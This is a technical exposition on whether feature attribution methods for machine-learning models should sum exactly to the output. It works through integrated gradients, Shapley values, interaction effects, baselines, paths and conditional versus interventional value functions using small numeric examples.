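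The linear credit score from earlier shows how much the individual shares can vary when the total is correct. The applicant scored 8 points more than the baseline applicant, and the shares in each row below add up to those 8 points, apart from rounding.

| Rule | Income | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × change | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Everything to the first feature | 8 | 0 | 0 |
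| In proportion to size, ignoring signs | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| First row plus (100, −100, 0) | 110 | −106 | 4 |

Only the first row matches how the score changes when one resets the features. Montavon and colleagues show that very different heatmaps can meet the same requirements, using one that divides the output equally among the pixels and one that assigns it all to the first pixel. The fourth row adapts a counterexample by Bach and colleagues, who divide the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Every share then has the same sign as the total, so the missed payments appear to raise the applicant's score by 2.4 points when they lower it by 6.

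### Rescaling and cancellation

One can also start from an existing attribution and force it to add up. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, in *Soft Local Completeness*, point out that this takes one multiplication. Each share becomes

$$a_i \times \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{a_1 + \cdots + a_n}.$$

Any attribution whose sum isn't zero can be made complete by rescaling it. For example, a flat map, which gives every pixel the same value, contains no information about the image or the model, but it is complete after rescaling.

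Rescaling can make the shares misleading by reversing their signs. The gradient of the credit score is $(0.5, -3, 2)$, which sums to −0.5. To make the shares sum to 8, we multiply them by $8 / (-0.5) = -16$, which gives $(-8, 48, -32)$. The total is now correct, but every sign is wrong. The three gradients are also in different units, which checking the total doesn't reveal either. When the factor is positive, rescaling preserves the order and relative sizes of the shares, so a test that only uses the ranking of features gives the same result before and after.

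Weiss Haddad and colleagues conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The flat map proves that it isn't sufficient. Their argument that it isn't necessary is empirical, because it depends on how well some incomplete methods perform.

The last row of the table shows that shares can sum to the output and still be wrong by any amount. An error of +100 for income and −100 for missed payments cancels in the sum, and so would errors of a million. Montavon and colleagues limit this cancellation with a second requirement that no share may be negative in models whose output is never negative. No share can then exceed the output, and when the output is zero, every share must be zero. But dividing the output equally, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, still meets both requirements. The second requirement also assumes that nothing in the input counts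 against the prediction. Missed payments do count against a credit score, so forbidding negative shares would introduce an error there.

Bach and colleagues consider a constraint on the order of the shares. If two inputs both contribute positively to a neuron with positive relevance, the one with the larger contribution should not receive less relevance. This constraint does not fix the exact values, and an equal division still satisfies it. Montavon and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and leave the rest to the choice of algorithm. The missing $n - 1$ conditions therefore come from the path, the average or the propagation rule, and the shares are only as well justified as that choice.

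Leave-one-out effects cannot always supply the missing conditions. There is one measurable effect for each of the $n$ features, so requiring each share to equal its leave-one-out effect and also requiring completeness gives $n + 1$ equations for $n$ unknowns. Outside linear models, these equations can contradict each other.

### An interaction effect has no single owner

Deng and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a model that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

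$$f = 3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}.$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The score is 5 with all three present and 0 in an empty room, which is the baseline. The book adds 3 points by itself. The other 2 points appear only when all three objects are present.

The Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, makes this separation for any value function:

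$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

A group's dividend is the part of its response that its smaller subgroups don't already account for. For two features and a baseline output of zero, it is the response to both minus the responses to each alone. For the three objects, subtracting the pairs' scores from the full score and adding back the single objects' scores gives $5 - (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) = 2$. The only other nonzero dividend is the book's, which is 3. The dividends of all non-empty subsets add up to the change in output from the baseline.

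Deng and colleagues derive the same quantity by writing the model as a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of the changes $x_i - x'_i$, so resetting a feature to its baseline makes every term that contains it vanish. The terms that contain exactly the features in $S$ sum to the Harsanyi dividend of $S$. A ReLU network has no such series, so they use smooth approximations of ReLU to reason about it. Computing the dividend itself requires only the model's outputs.

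Attribution methods now have to assign the 2 points to the objects. Shapley values credit them to the last of the three objects to join, and each object is last in a third of the orders. The shares are therefore $3 + \tfrac23$ for the book and $\tfrac23$ each for the desk and the lamp, which sum to 5. The leave-one-out effects are 5, 2 and 2, because removing any one object eliminates the whole interaction. These sum to 9 because they count the 2 points three times.

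One can compare both attributions with what the model does when objects are removed.

| Removed | Actual drop | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Desk | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Desk and lamp | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Completeness guarantees only the last row. The Shapley values understate the other three drops. The leave-one-out effects are right for single objects but add up to twice the drop for the desk and the lamp together. No attribution can get all the drops right, because the desk's share and the lamp's share would each have to be 2, and their sum would also have to be 2.

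This problem comes from giving each feature a single number, so more samples or a better algorithm can't remove it. No particular share of the 2 points belongs to the desk, because they depend on the desk and another feature together.

### Principles for dividing interactions

The full set of Deng and colleagues' principles for a faithful attribution has three parts:

- Low approximation error: the attribution should take account of nearly all the independent and interaction effects in the model.
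- No allocation to unrelated features: an independent effect goes only to its own feature, and an interaction effect goes only to the features that take part in it.
- Complete allocation: the portions of each effect add up to exactly that effect.

An attribution that covers every effect and allocates each one completely is also complete in the ordinary sense. The principles are stricter, however, because the shares of each effect must sum to that effect. Deng and colleagues assess fourteen methods as follows.

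| Methods | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Shapley values, Deep SHAP, both DeepLIFT rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation with the epsilon rule | no | yes | yes |
| Relevance propagation with the αβ rule, deep Taylor decomposition | yes | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out effects, prediction difference | yes | yes | no |
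| Occlusion of whole patches | yes | no | no |

Grad-CAM scores locations in a convolutional layer, and prediction difference averages leave-one-out effects over several baselines. The methods in the second row keep only first-order terms. They satisfy complete allocation because they distribute those terms in full, even though their shares may not sum to the output difference. The αβ rule fails because inputs that increase a neuron's value can receive part of an interaction that occurs only among inputs that decrease it. For DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and relevance propagation, the theorems describe one layer at a time, so satisfying the principles at each layer doesn't establish that the attribution satisfies them for the whole network.

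In the study room, the principles require

$$a_{\text{book}} = 3 + 2w_1, \qquad a_{\text{desk}} = 2w_2, \qquad a_{\text{lamp}} = 2w_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

The Shapley values set each weight to a third. But the principles equally allow $(5, 0, 0)$, $(3, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 2)$, which each give all of the interaction to one object. They also allow negative weights. With weights of −2/3, 5/6 and 5/6, the formula returns 1.67 for every object, which is the flat attribution again. A method that always returned flat attributions would still violate the principles, because for the model $3 \cdot \text{book}$ it would give two thirds of the book's effect to the desk and the lamp. But for the study-room model alone, the principles allow every complete attribution unless negative weights are also ruled out.

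Two methods that both satisfy completeness can still divide the same interaction differently. Take the term $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives the features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, in proportion to their powers, while Shapley values give them a third each. The output is 1 if all three features are present and 0 if any is missing, exactly as for $x_1 x_2 x_3$. Switching features on and off therefore can't distinguish the two functions, so it can't justify the unequal split. Small changes near the input can distinguish them, because the output of the first function rises twice as fast with $x_1$ as with $x_2$. Integrated gradients uses the function's values between the baseline and the input, whereas Shapley values here use only the outputs with each feature set to either its baseline or its input value.

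Deng and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends on the task, and that the equal split may suit images better because integrated gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones. Their formula doesn't quite support this reason, since its weights depend on a variable's exponent, not its value. They also warn that satisfying all three principles doesn't make an attribution ideal. In their tests on small networks for handwritten digits, methods that satisfied the principles usually predicted the effect of perturbations with less error, but a low error didn't guarantee that a method satisfied them.

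### Shapley values as a compromise between subsets

Single removals are only some of the changes a user might care about. A more ambitious attribution would predict the response to every subset of features:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = v(S) - v(\varnothing) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

There are $2^n$ such equations. The one for the empty set is trivial, which leaves 7 for three features and 1,048,575 for twenty. Completeness is the equation for the full set. Weiss Haddad and colleagues use the term "local completeness" for agreement on one part of the input, and note that achieving it for all parts at once is often infeasible. All the equations can hold only if every interaction effect is zero, because the left-hand side of each just adds up separate contributions.

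Shapley values are the best compromise in the sense that, among all complete attributions, they minimise the weighted squared error over the equations for the other non-empty subsets. Kernel SHAP performs this fit. For three features all the weights are 1/3, so one can do the fit for the study room by hand. The desk and the lamp play the same role, so they get the same share $t$, which leaves $5 - 2t$ for the book. The six squared errors add up to $12t^2 - 16t + 12$, which is smallest at $t = 2/3$. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 each for the desk and the lamp and 11/3 for the book, with a total squared error of 6.67. The total is 18.67 for the flat attribution and 12 for giving all 5 points to the book.

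However, which attribution is "best" depends on the weights. Consider the model $\text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp}$ with a third variable, chair, that it ignores, and suppose all three objects are present. Fitting only the responses to single objects, which are all zero, gives a best complete attribution of 1/3 to each object, including the chair. Fitting only the pairs gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Equal weights give the Shapley values, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With more features, the Kernel SHAP weights are far from equal. For ten features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The fit therefore gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, and may be a poor guide for a user who wants to remove half of an image.

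Requiring attributions to sum exactly to the output can also make them less accurate across subsets. In the study room, the attribution $(3, 0, 0)$ predicts the response to every subset correctly except the full one, which it underestimates by 2. Its squared error over all seven subsets is 4, compared with 6.67 for the Shapley values. Without the constraint on the sum, the least-squares solution is $(3.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, which has an error of 2.5 but sums to 3.75 instead of 5.

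Each feature belongs to half of all subsets, so the predictions of a complete attribution, averaged over all subsets, always equal half of the total change, or 2.5 for the study room. The model's actual responses average only 1.75, because most subsets lack the objects needed for the interaction. Every complete attribution therefore overestimates the average response by 0.75, however it divides the 5 points.

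### How large must the error be?

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely any set of per-feature contributions can satisfy the equation above for every subset of features. The paper focuses on networks that compute their prediction as a sum of such contributions, but its proofs allow the contributions to be any numbers, so the results also apply to attributions of an existing model. The insertion error for a subset is the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation, with a baseline of zero, and the total insertion error is the sum of these errors over all subsets.

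Their main theorem concerns a function of $d$ features, each 0 or 1. The function splits the features into three equal parts, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and adds the product of all features in $S_1$ and $S_2$ to the product of all features in $S_2$ and $S_3$. Finding the contributions with the smallest total error is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are linear. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose permitted solutions each give a lower bound on the original minimum. The theorem states that no per-feature attribution can have a total error below a bound obtained this way. Complete attributions are a special case, so the theorem applies to them too.

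The theorem does not establish how fast the bound grows. You et al. computed the bound for $d$ from 2 to 20 and fitted an exponential curve, which rises by about 22% with each added feature. They conjecture that the growth remains exponential beyond that range.

Even if the conjecture holds, its significance depends on the number of subsets, which doubles with each added feature. For 18 features, an attribution of all zeros has a total insertion error of 128, because the function is zero for almost every subset. That averages less than 0.0005 over the 262,144 subsets, while the function reaches 2. So a low total insertion error may just mean that the attribution predicts zero everywhere and the function is usually zero.

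You et al. similarly define a deletion error as the absolute difference between the drop in output when a subset of features is removed and the sum of those features' contributions. For a single product of $d$ features, they again use linear programming to prove a lower bound on the error, and fit an exponential to the computed values. This time the fitted curve nearly doubles with each added feature.

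All features play the same role here, so equal shares are among the best solutions. For even $d$, a share of $2/d$ is optimal and gives the minimum total deletion error, $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which grows exponentially with $d$. The table compares three attributions for a product of 20 features, all equal to 1, so the output is also 1.

| Share of each feature | Sum of shares | Total insertion error | Total deletion error |
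|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 524,287 | 524,287 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 |

The attribution that best predicts insertions sums to 0, and the one that best predicts removals sums to twice the output. The complete attribution, in the middle row, predicts neither as well and is off by about half of the output on average for both kinds of change. It errs because it uses the same share per feature to predict both, although adding any incomplete set of features to the baseline has no effect and removing even one feature from the input has the full effect.

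### Why groups escape the bound

The bounds disappear if contributions can belong to groups of features. In the definitions of You and colleagues, an insertion adds a group's contribution only if it includes every member of the group, and a removal loses that contribution if it includes any member. Two groups are enough for the study room. The book alone contributes 3 points, and the desk, lamp and book together contribute 2. Removing the desk, the lamp or both loses 2 points, because the group's contribution can be lost only once. Removing the book loses 5. These changes all match the model's, as do the changes for every insertion.

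You et al. prove that for any polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features, $m$ groups suffice for zero insertion and deletion error. Each group receives the value of its terms, which become zero when any feature in the group is set to zero. The Harsanyi dividends also achieve zero error for an arbitrary value function, but they may require a separate group for each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets of the $n$ features.

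The method gains its accuracy by leaving each interaction undivided, but it can require an unmanageable number of groups. Sum-of-Parts limits the number by learning the groups, and uses at most 20 in the experiments. An attention module selects 20% of the features for each group, a pretrained model makes a prediction from each group separately, and a second module weights the predictions before adding them up. The theorem assumes that the groups match the terms of the function, but learned groups may not, and You and colleagues acknowledge that badly aligned or too few groups produce errors. The weighted sum also replaces the pretrained model's prediction from the whole input. The group contributions add up exactly to the new model's output, but they don't necessarily explain the original model's prediction.

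## How do the baseline, the path and the meaning of "absent" change the shares?

A feature's contribution depends on what it means for the feature to be absent, and neither the model nor the input determines that. The sum stays exact for any baseline, path or value function, but each of these choices can move credit from one feature to another or reverse the sign of a feature's attribution.

### The baseline

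In the earlier loan formula, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, $x_1$ is the amount the applicant's income supports and $x_2$ is the amount the collateral covers. The applicant is at $(3, 1)$, so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Required sum | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
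| (2, 2) | 2 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The baselines $(0, 0)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ all have an output of zero, so they pass the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. But whether income or collateral gets credit for the loan depends on which of them is used. With $(2, 2)$ as the baseline, collateral counts against the applicant. None of these rows is wrong, because each compares the applicant with a different person.

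At the baseline $(3, 0)$, income gets a share of zero because it equals its baseline value. Each integrated gradients share has $x_i - x'_i$ as a factor, so a feature at its baseline value gets zero however the model uses it. Shapley values with a single baseline also give it zero, because swapping a value for an identical one changes nothing. The zero is correct for the change from the baseline, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores income, because the loan falls to zero if income does.

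With a black baseline, black pixels in an image can't receive any credit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels very probably helped the model to recognise it. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show an attribution for a Dobermann that skips the black parts of the dog and credits the white background. In skin-cancer images, dark colour is evidence of melanoma, but a black baseline gives the lesion almost no importance. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore uses random noise as the baseline instead.

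Using another constant colour as the baseline would only change which pixels get no credit. Expected gradients avoids this by averaging over baselines from the dataset, so a black pixel gets credit relative to every image in which that pixel isn't black. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* illustrates the difference on an ImageNet classifier, where integrated gradients with a black baseline fails to highlight black pixels. The example shows that dark pixels can receive credit, but not that they receive the right amount.

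Sundararajan and colleagues accept both black and noise images as ways to represent the absence of objects, but prefer black because it can give cleaner maps of edges. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that both are outliers for a model trained on photographs, so a comparison with either may mean little. A near-zero score isn't enough to make a baseline neutral, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that every baseline contains an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

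Zero remains the usual baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) partly justifies this by noting that an all-zero input gives zero output for every class if the network has no biases and its nonlinearities pass through the origin. With biases, the output is often still near zero, so the paper describes the choice as reasonable, "although arbitrary".

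### Adding a constant to the data

The meaning of zero depends on how the data is encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) test whether attributions depend on it too. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input and change the first layer's biases from $b$ to $b - w^\top m$, which cancels the shift. The modified network has the same weights, outputs and gradients as the original. They require the attributions to stay the same too, and call this input invariance.

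A two-pixel image shows how a method can fail. Let $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$, with white encoded as 1 and black as 0, and let the image be $(1, 0)$. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$. Subtracting 1 from every pixel turns the same image into $(0, -1)$, and the adjusted model $f_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2$ still outputs 1. From a zero baseline, the shares are now $(0, -1)$. They correctly sum to the output minus the baseline output, $1 - 2$, but the white pixel gets no credit because zero now encodes white.

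Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Both versions classify 98.3% of the images correctly. The plain gradient gives identical maps for both. Gradient times input, relevance propagation with the z rule, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give different maps. Integrated gradients passes the test if the baseline is an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the inputs.

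It fails again when the constant is itself a picture. With an image of checkered boxes as $m$, the boxes appear in the attribution of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues then chose $m$ to produce a hand-drawn cat. For a desired map $\hat{s}$ they solve

$$(x + m)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \hat{s}$$

for $m$, pixel by pixel, and clip the result to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stays visible. A cat then shows up in the explanation of the digit, also for integrated gradients with either baseline. The one attribution method that withstands the manipulation in their tests is PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data.

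For integrated gradients, adding $m$ to the baseline as well corrects the problem exactly. Every difference $x_i - x'_i$ and every gradient along the line is then the same as before, so the shares are too. Without this correction, the shares can change because an all-zeros baseline no longer represents the darkest value after the shift. But the user has to know how the data was changed to make the correction. The z rule can't be corrected this way because it has no explicit baseline. Normalising the data can undo this kind of shift, though Kindermans and colleagues caution that it won't cover every transformation. They also observe that a person would notice a cat in a digit but might not notice the equivalent in audio or text.

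### The path

Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients could follow many paths, and all of them give the same sum. Consider $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. Along the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^k)$, the shares are

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^k\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad a_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot k\alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The straight line has $k = 1$ and splits the output equally. With $k = 9$, $x_1$ gets 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.9, and a large enough $k$ gives $x_2$ almost all of the output.

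The path also determines which gradients count. On a straight line, the gradient at a nearly black image has the same weight as the gradient at the actual image, although the model may never have seen anything like the former. Suppose $x_1$ is a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the applicant owns a home, and the model has learned

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 12\,x_1 x_2 (1 - x_1)^2.$$

The last term is zero whenever $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so for every real applicant the model is just $x_1 + x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 2, both slopes are 1, and with a zero baseline both leave-one-out effects are 1. But integrated gradients returns $(0, 2)$, because its straight-line path passes through fractional values of $x_1$, such as owning half a home, that no real applicant has. Along that path, the last term subtracts 1 from the share of $x_1$ and adds 1 to that of $x_2$. Any term that is zero at both ends of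 the path contributes shares that sum to zero, so checking the total can't detect it.

Real cases are harder to recognise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that the mean state, a common baseline for climate and weather models, may never occur in a high-dimensional system. Even between two physically possible states, the line may pass through physically meaningless ones, which add unrealistic sensitivities to the attributions. Sarpong and Commey explain the problem in terms of training, which did not constrain the gradients outside the data. Long stretches of the path where the output barely changes can also cause trouble. The small gradients there can point in directions unrelated to the path, and Zhuo and Ge argue that they add up to noise in the background of the image.

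*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) addresses the noise by using the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest partial derivatives towards their final values. The path has the same endpoints as the straight line and is at most $\sqrt{N}$ times as long for $N$ features. The number of gradient evaluations grows in the same way as for the straight line, but the evaluations for one image can't run in parallel because each step depends on the previous one.

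For the home-ownership model, this rule removes the noise and gives $(1, 1)$. After an arbitrarily small first step, $x_1$ has the smaller slope and completes its move before $x_2$ moves appreciably, so the extra term contributes nothing. The same rule does much worse on $x_1 x_2$, where it divides the interaction almost arbitrarily. From the baseline $(0.01, 0)$, the slope for $x_1$ is 0 and the slope for $x_2$ is 0.01, so $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ gets the entire output. From $(0, 0.01)$, $x_2$ moves first and $x_1$ gets the entire output. Both baselines have an output of 0, and switching from the first to the second changes integrated gradients only from $(0.495, 0.505)$ to $(0.505, 0.495)$.

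IG², the method of Zhuo and Ge, changes the baseline as well. It works backwards from the input:

1. Pick a reference example from another class, such as a 6 to explain a 5.
2. Change the input in small steps so that its representation in a late layer of the network comes closer to that of the reference.
3. Use the last point as the baseline and the steps in between as the path.
4. Add up the gradients of the original class score along this path, each multiplied by the corresponding step.

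The pixels the network uses to distinguish the two classes change most and so receive most of the credit, and black pixels are no longer excluded. A drawback is that the attributions now sum to the difference from the output at an artificial image, which varies with the input and the chosen reference. Finding this image by gradient search on the model also resembles constructing an adversarial example, the kind of baseline Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. Zhuo and Ge respond that matching the representation of a real reference example makes the changes meaningful.

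Other variants stay closer to the data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image and paths that stay within what a generative model can produce. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) integrates the change in the model's expected response as the method gradually reveals information about the features, rather than moving through points in the input space.

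One can even keep the path and change only how each step's gain is split. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) writes a family of methods as

$$a_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i^{(k)} = 1,$$

where $\delta f^{(k)}$ is the change in output at step $k$. Since the weights sum to 1 at every step, the shares sum to the total change. Integrated gradients corresponds approximately to weights proportional to the gradient, and a method called IDGI to weights proportional to its square. When the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and both features move equally, the former splits the gain 75 to 25 and the latter 90 to 10.

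### Shares and slopes

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that complete attributions can conflict with the model's behaviour near the input. Their example uses the baseline $(0, 0)$ and a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Slopes at the input | Part of the line with slopes (1, 3) | Integrated gradients | Output |
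|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 2/3 | (2.5, 3.5) | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 1/2 | (4, 4) | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 1/4 | (10, 6) | 16 |

At all three inputs, the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Yet $x_2$ has the larger share at the first input, the shares are equal at the second, and $x_1$ has the larger share at the third, because part of each line runs through the region where the two slopes are swapped.

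Srinivas and Fleuret generalise from this. A piecewise linear model, such as a ReLU network, divides its inputs into regions, each with a fixed weight vector $w$ and constant $b$. They say that an attribution depends only weakly on the input if $w$ and $b$ alone determine it within each region, so that it doesn't change from point to point. This conflicts with completeness as a plain sum, because constant shares can't add up to an output that varies within the region. The linear credit score already violates weak dependence. Raising the applicant's income from 60 to 70 raises the share of income from 10 to 15, as it should.

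Srinivas and Fleuret therefore prove the result for a looser kind of completeness, which requires only a fixed rule that recovers the output from the attribution and the input. The proof counts parameters. In a linear region, a model with $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ weights and a constant), but an attribution has only $D$ numbers. Two models that differ in the region must therefore sometimes have the same attribution there, and the rule would have to return two different outputs from the same attribution and input. With a baseline, the rule may also use the attribution at the baseline, but it still fails unless the constants of the input's region and the baseline's region differ by the same amount in both models. Srinivas and Fleuret name two exceptions, networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region. The counting argument also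 assumes that the attribution varies continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one could encode $D + 1$ numbers in $D$ by interleaving their digits, although nobody could read the resulting attribution.

Their example, however, doesn't need the theorem. Both regions that the line crosses have a constant of zero, so the slopes $(3, 1)$ and the input are enough to recover the outputs 6, 8 and 16. The shares look odd because they accumulate over the whole line.

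Is that a fault? The original function jumps at the borders of its regions, so no ReLU network can compute it. A continuous function with the same values along the line is

$$f = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

Integrated gradients gives the same numbers for it. But this function is the sum of one function of $x_1$ and one function of $x_2$, so there is no interaction to divide. At $(4, 4)$ the $x_1$ part is $4 + 6 = 10$ and the $x_2$ part is $12 - 6 = 6$. Resetting $x_1$ lowers the output by exactly 10, resetting $x_2$ lowers it by exactly 6, and every path and every order of the features gives the same shares. These shares correctly measure how much each feature has changed the output from the baseline, which is what someone explaining the present score needs. They fail only as predictions of the effect of further changes, so someone looking for the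 best next improvement needs the slopes. For example, $x_2$ contributes more to the score of an applicant at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but a small increase in $x_1$ would raise that score three times as much as the same increase in $x_2$.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose to keep both properties by giving shares to the biases as well. For a ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j},$$

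which is exact and needs no baseline. For the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the formula assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer constant and nothing to $x$. The sum is right, but like the plain gradient, the formula gives the only feature no credit for the output's rise.

### What does the model output when a feature is absent?

With Shapley values, the decision about absence lies in the value function. Instead of inserting one baseline value, one can average over the values a missing feature might have taken, and there are two ways to do that. The conditional value function averages over the cases that match the known features:

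$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The interventional one, also known as marginal, sets the known features to their values and draws the missing features as if they had nothing to do with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ denotes the missing features. Both equal the average output when no feature is known and $f(x)$ when all are, so the shares have the same sum.

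The simplest disagreement needs a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let $f = x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and that both have a mean of 0. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the values are:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the conditional value function and $(1, 0)$ for the interventional one. The conditional value function gives $x_2$ half the credit because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$.

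Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary version of this example to argue that the conditional values are conceptually wrong. Under Shapley's axioms, a player who adds nothing gets zero, but the axioms apply to $v$, and the conditional $v$ depends on $x_2$ even if $f$ doesn't. They argue for the interventional expectation instead, on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers someone enters into the program. The real features may have unknown causal relations with one another, but the numbers are by construction the causes of the output, and one can change any of them alone. The interventional expectation is the effect of doing so, so computing it requires no causal knowledge of the outside world. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* had defined SHAP by the conditional expectation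 and used the interventional one as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, raise the same objection about unused features and add that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose we estimate the conditional expectation from records of past applicants, and nobody else in the records shares any of this applicant's values. Any one feature then identifies the applicant, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every non-empty $S$, and all features receive equal shares. If the applicant's credit score is 8 points above average and there are three features, each receives 2.67 points, including the missed payments that lowered the score. Practical methods replace exact matches with a model of the feature distribution, so the shares also depend on that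 second model.

The case for conditional values is that interventional ones can depend on inputs that never occur. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, but computing the interventional $v(\{2\})$ means feeding the model pairs in which they differ. The models $f = x_1$ and $h = 101x_1 - 100x_2$ agree on every input in the data, yet their interventional shares are $(1, 0)$ and $(101, -100)$ respectively. The conditional shares are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that interventional ones mislead when features depend strongly on each other, because the model's output at implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly objects that interventional values overemphasise the algebraic form of the model.

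Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that the choice depends on the application. Their first example is a linear model, $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, at $(1, 1, 1)$ with feature means of 0. If the features are independent, both kinds of Shapley value are $(1, 2, 3)$. If the features are normally distributed, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have unit variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional shares are $(1,\; 2 + \rho/2,\; 3 - \rho/2)$. These still sum to 6, but a positive correlation brings the shares of $x_2$ and $x_3$ closer together. Chen and colleagues also used health-survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years, without giving it body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under conditional Shapley values, because it correlates with features the model uses.

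To test which kind of Shapley value is more useful, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each kind. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. But the model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's interventional share is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The test therefore largely measures the same quantity that the interventional ranking is based on. It does show that the conditional ranking is a poor guide for an applicant who wants a different decision, because it can credit features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect.

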